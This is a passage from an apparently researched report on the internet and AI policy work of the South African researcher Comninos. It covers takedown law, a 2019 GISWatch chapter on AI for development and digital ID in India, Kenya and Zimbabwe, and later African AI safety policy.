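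Parliament changed the rule on foreign agreements only slightly. The power to make them now belongs to the "National Executive" rather than the President alone, and the Act refers to Parliament approving them. The section still gives judges no role in making them. Separate rules that would involve a judge in handling foreign requests for help had not come into force by March 2026.

No evidence was found that the drafters acted on Comninos's submission in particular. Right2Know and the EFF raised many of the same objections, and parts of industry also opposed the draft. Another problem with the copyright clause was that the government was already revising copyright law separately.

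### The takedown rules in 2026

The takedown system that Comninos criticised in 2012 still operates. ISPA's *Take-down Notice (TDN) Statistics*, online in September 2026, describes the association as a recognised industry body that handles notices for all its members. In a paper on internet blocking, ISPA (2026) also treats the ECT Act's protection for providers that merely carry data as still in force. The Cybercrimes Act replaced the ECT Act's old computer crime offences but did not amend its safe harbour. These sources do not give the current text of section 77, so it may have been amended since. However, no sign was found that authors had gained a right to a hearing.

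The Cybercrimes Act would add a second way to remove some posts, through the courts. Someone who tells the police about a threat, an incitement to violence or the sharing of an intimate image could ask a magistrate to order the post's removal. A court would at least make the decision, but the magistrate could order removal without first hearing the post's author. The provider would have 14 days to ask the court to cancel the order. An author accused of the crime could not use that procedure, though the ordinary rules on appeal and review would apply. These provisions had not come into force by March 2026 either.

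## The 2019 survey of AI in developing countries

Comninos's main work on AI is *Artificial intelligence for sustainable human development*, a chapter in the 2019 edition of GISWatch. He wrote it with Emily Shobana Muller of Imperial College London and Grace Mutung'u of Strathmore University in Kenya. The chapter doesn't list who wrote which part, so its arguments should be credited to all three.

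The GISWatch edition *Artificial intelligence* (2019) contains 40 country reports, three regional reports and eight thematic reports, and lists Comninos on its advisory committee. Sassetti and Machado (2019) reported that it was launched at that year's Internet Governance Forum.

The chapter's subject is AI for development (AI4D), the use of AI for goals such as health, food security and education in poorer countries.

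### A table of uses and harms

The United Nations has set 17 Sustainable Development Goals for 2030, from ending poverty to protecting the oceans. For each goal, Comninos, Muller and Mutung'u listed things AI might do to help and, in the next column, harms it might cause. They took their examples from journal articles, news reports, project websites and other chapters of the same edition. They gave no rule for choosing them, and did not rate how well an application worked or how likely a harm was. The table is therefore a guide to what people were trying, hoping for and worrying about in 2019, and poor evidence of whether AI was helping. These are four of its rows, shortened:

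| Goal | Possible use of AI | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Clean water and sanitation | Better water management | "Smart" sanitation projects in India have reinforced caste bias |
| Clean energy | Energy forecasts and smart grids | Training one language model could emit more carbon dioxide than an American car does in its lifetime |
| Reduced inequalities | Detecting inequality in four British cities from statistics and street images | Poland's benefit algorithms have discriminated against mothers, disabled people and rural residents |
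| Life below water | Tracking fishing fleets to find overfishing and human trafficking | Helping oil and gas companies drill under the sea |

Credit scoring comes under the first goal, ending poverty. Banks usually want to see a credit history, which many poor people don't have. Machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past data, can use other information to predict whether someone will repay a loan. But the harms listed in this row are about digital ID and poverty maps that lack local detail. None concerns lending, so the row omits the most obvious danger, that a program trained on past loans may repeat past discrimination.

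In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) mention what they call an anecdotal account of such a case in South Africa, where lending software rejected more applications because black women were missing from its historical data. Lending of this kind has grown. According to the MIT Kuo Sharper Center, the Tanzanian service Tigo Nivushe has made more than 130,000 loans to farmers based on their mobile money activity. That number doesn't show whether the loans left the farmers better off.

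In health, AI could track epidemics, monitor pregnant women for dangerously high blood pressure, speed up the search for drugs and help doctors with diagnosis. South Africa's MomConnect was already using a chatbot to communicate with mothers. But the three authors feared a new divide between patients with and without access to AI, and noted that many projects had no safeguards for patient information.

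They also worried that AI could replace staff in health systems that were already losing trained people to other countries. This could just as easily be a benefit. South Africa and Zambia now use software to look for tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and where radiologists are scarce, the software may be doing work that nobody did before. Segun and colleagues raise the more basic problem that a power cut can stop a diagnostic tool when a patient needs it.

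The row for cities lists vague uses ("smart cities" and "urban management") but a specific harm, the Zimbabwean face-recognition case, which the authors discuss again under digital ID. Several other rows are just as uneven. For climate change, the only opportunity listed is that AI can help to tackle it.

### Who holds the data

Governments need statistics to plan, and national statistical offices have traditionally collected them through censuses and household surveys, often with foreign aid. Surveys cost money, and some households are hard to reach. But mobile operators and social networks constantly collect data as people use their services. Comninos, Muller and Mutung'u call this "supply-side" data, as opposed to the "demand-side" data that researchers get by asking households.

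Their argument about power comes largely from Linnet Taylor and Dennis Broeders, whose 2015 paper *In the Name of Development* they quote at length. Donors used to work with a country's own statistical office. Now they can often get consumer data from a company more cheaply and use it in place of a survey. Taylor and Broeders saw two consequences:

- Companies become development actors. When they expand into a poor country to sell services, they also acquire the data that donors want.
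- Populations acquire "data doubles", descriptions built from phone and internet records that exist alongside the official statistics and may differ from them.

The GISWatch chapter also questions whether company data represents everyone fairly. People who rarely go online leave few records, so a programme that relies on those records may miss them. Even simple counts can mislead. The International Telecommunication Union gets its figures on mobile phone use from operators, who often count inactive SIM cards, and many people own several SIM cards to save money.

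This is a good argument, although Comninos's employer, Research ICT Africa, runs household surveys and so had a stake in it. The argument resembles his 2011 warning that online posts did not represent the Arab demonstrators.

The chapter gives no example of a donor dropping a survey in favour of company data, or of a programme failing as a result. Its own table even recommends mobile phone records for mapping poverty. The two positions are compatible if somebody keeps running surveys to check the company data, so the danger is probably that donors will stop paying for those surveys.

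### Digital ID

Digital ID means a state identity system built on a central database, often with fingerprints or other body measurements. The three authors counted it as AI4D because such systems recognise people using computer vision, the branch of AI that analyses images.

They thought there was a strong case for it. Almost 40% of people over 15 in low-income countries had no ID, according to 2018 World Bank figures, and the poorest were the least likely to have one. Without ID it is harder to enrol a child in school, find a job, get a loan or use government services. The UN has a target of legal identity for everyone by 2030. About 2.1 billion people, a third of the developing world, received some social protection, such as cash or food, so a fault in an ID system that controls access to it could do great harm.

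#### India

India's Aadhaar scheme, under way since 2008, gives residents a number linked to their personal details and biometric data. Many welfare programmes require it. The chapter quotes the researcher Silvia Masiero, who warns that enrolled people may be refused help because the system fails to recognise them, and that people who have not enrolled may have no access to help.

The authors also wrote that only people on the National Register of Citizens could have Aadhaar, and that more than 1.9 million people in the state of Assam might be left off the register and so lose both Aadhaar and citizenship. To qualify for the register, people had to show that they or an ancestor had been on an electoral roll before 1971. The claim that Aadhaar depends on the register is doubtful, because the chapter also describes Aadhaar as a scheme for every resident.

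Their account of the law was out of date too. They repeated Taylor and Broeders's description of an agency with little legal framework, but by 2018 India had an Aadhaar Act and the Supreme Court had upheld its welfare provisions. According to The India Forum's *Rights in the Aadhaar Machine*, the judges accepted the government's assurance that nobody would lose benefits for lack of Aadhaar, and declined to examine recognition failures. That ruling would have strengthened the chapter's argument, since it left the people Masiero worried about with little protection.

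Aadhaar has since enrolled 94% of the population, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025). In July 2025 Business Standard reported 2.29 billion identity checks in one month, and said that Himachal Pradesh had become the first state to use Aadhaar face recognition for food rations. Officials there expected it to reduce failed checks. In *Automating Exclusion*, Kishwar and Goyal (2026) want the government to guarantee an offline way to claim food and to publish how often the system refuses people. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether face recognition has reduced refusals.

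The authors feared that people without recognised citizenship would be unable to get Aadhaar. In 2025 the dispute was instead about whether people who had Aadhaar could vote, after the Election Commission said that it was not sufficient proof of citizenship for voter registration in the state of Bihar. The Supreme Court later accepted it as proof of voters' identity but not of their citizenship (LatestLaws, *SC clarifies Aadhaar can be used for Voter Verification, not citizenship*, 2026). In June 2026 the court asked the central and state governments to respond to a petition that would restrict Aadhaar to proving identity (News On AIR, *SC seeks responses from Centre, States on plea to use Aadhaar*, 2026).

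#### Kenya

Kenya's scheme was called Huduma Namba, Swahili for "service number". A bill of August 2019 proposed a central database, a unique identifier for each person and a card that people would have to show to use government services. The biometric data could include fingerprints, irises, voices and earlobe shape. The government had also wanted to collect DNA and GPS coordinates, but the High Court had temporarily stopped it from doing so and from making the card compulsory.

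The main concern in the GISWatch chapter was that Huduma Namba would build on older discrimination. Nubian, Shona and Makonde people already faced long vetting before they could get identity documents. If a new system requires the old documents, people who could never get them are shut out again, from every service that uses the card. The scheme also recorded ethnicity, which worried many Kenyans because of the country's recent history.

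These warnings concerned a system that had barely started, and the survey had no figures on how many people the system had excluded. The warnings about data protection gained support in October 2021, when the High Court ruled that the government had acted unlawfully by issuing Huduma cards without first assessing the risks to personal data. In 2023 a new government began work on a successor, Maisha Namba.

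#### Zimbabwe

In the third case, the chapter says, Zimbabwe's government shared its national ID database with CloudWalk, a Chinese company, under an agreement with China. People had given the state their details to get an ID, and CloudWalk would use them to train face-recognition software.

African faces are probably valuable to such a company because face recognition has often worked badly on dark skin. Segun and colleagues cite a study in which the error rate was 0.8% for light-skinned men and 34.7% for dark-skinned women. Better data could reduce these errors, but it would also make the software more useful for watching Africans. The chapter relies on press reports for this case and does not give the number of records Zimbabwe handed over or the terms of the transfer.

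### What the authors recommended

Comninos, Muller and Mutung'u wanted every country to adopt a strong regulatory framework for AI and train people to enforce data protection law. They thought a country should, where possible, have that law in place before introducing digital ID. They rejected the idea that data protection is a "luxury" that can wait until a country is richer. Comninos and Seneque had made a similar call in 2014.

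They also wanted researchers and politicians to talk more, and the people most affected to take part from the beginning, so that countries would not simply import solutions. Their model for local skills was the Deep Learning Indaba, a yearly meeting of African AI researchers and students that had brought 700 people to Nairobi in 2019 and had 27 satellite events across the continent. They added that poor connections, low literacy and expensive data would limit the benefits of AI, as they had limited those of earlier technology.

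The advice on data protection fits the Zimbabwean case best. It does less for an Indian whose fingerprint the scanner cannot read, or a Kenyan who cannot get the documents needed to enrol. A government could protect everyone's data and still refuse both of them. They need another way to prove who they are and somewhere to appeal, but the chapter proposes neither. The phrase "where possible" also allows a large exception, since a government that wants to move quickly can always say that waiting was not possible.

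### The forum group and later AI work

Where Comninos's staff page mentions the Internet Governance Forum's group on AI, a word is missing where his role should be. The group's own report supplies it. The Internet Governance Forum's *Best Practice Forum on Internet of Things, Big Data, Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists him as one of three co-coordinators, with Concettina Cassa and Michael Nelson. (The "internet of things" means everyday devices that connect to the internet.)

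The earliest dated sign of Comninos's work on AI policy is the agenda in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2018 BPF Artifical Intelligence, Big Data & Internet of Things* (2018), which lists him and Maarten Botterman as chairs or moderators of a session on 14 November 2018. He also moderated the group's session in Berlin on 28 November 2019 with Cassa. Digital Watch's *Best practice forum on IoT, big data, and AI* (2019) summarises the speakers' remarks at that session but none of his.

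The group's main idea was "justified trust". People who trust a technology too little miss its benefits, and people who trust it too much expose themselves to risks they don't understand. The group's report and the GISWatch chapter discuss several of the same concerns, including biased algorithms, privacy and unequal access to the benefits.

The report drew on open discussions, a survey and contributions from many people, so it does not reliably show what Comninos himself thought. It repeats advice from 2018 that industry self-regulation "may be the best way forward" on security flaws, for fear that regulation would stall innovation. The chapter, by contrast, calls for strong regulation in every country.

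No AI paper, talk or podcast episode by Comninos from after January 2020 has come to light.

### African AI policy in 2025-2026

Many of the chapter's concerns are still current. Segun and colleagues, including Rachel Adams and Paul Plantinga, who co-wrote the South African report in the 2019 GISWatch, describe activists' fears about face-recognition cameras in Bulawayo, Zimbabwe. In Uganda, police said such cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects. The data protection problem has changed somewhat. In 2019 the chapter's concern was countries with no law or a weak one, whereas Segun and colleagues say many African states now have laws but struggle to enforce them.

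Governments remain more interested in AI's benefits than in its safety. For *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 speeches and statements, and the AI strategies of 13 African countries and the African Union. They rated the emphasis on development high in every strategy, but attention to safety high only in Nigeria's and Morocco's, and low in six. These ratings are two readers' judgements of official documents, in which governments may promise more than they can do. Like the 2019 authors, Iluobe and Selvan reject the view that safety is a luxury that can wait, and they call the supposed trade-off between safety and innovation largely artificial.

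They found that governments said little about the concentration of power or dependence on foreign technology. Comninos, Muller and Mutung'u had discussed an early form of this problem in 2019, companies' control of development data.

The chapter also leaves out deepfakes, AI-assisted fraud, election disinformation and military AI, all of which are prominent risks now. Military AI had its own chapter in the same edition. Segun and colleagues discuss all four risks. They found that only 26.8% of the states measured had taken any concrete action on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. They propose an African AI safety institute and tests in more than 25 African languages.

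The chapter also does not discuss how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend (AI alignment) or the possibility that people could lose control of them. In her introduction to the edition, Vidushi Marda of the rights group ARTICLE 19 cited images of superintelligent machines treating humans like "housecats" as an example of how popular accounts of AI lack nuance. Comninos was on the advisory committee, but that doesn't show he shared Marda's opinion. No statement by him on alignment or loss of control has come to light.
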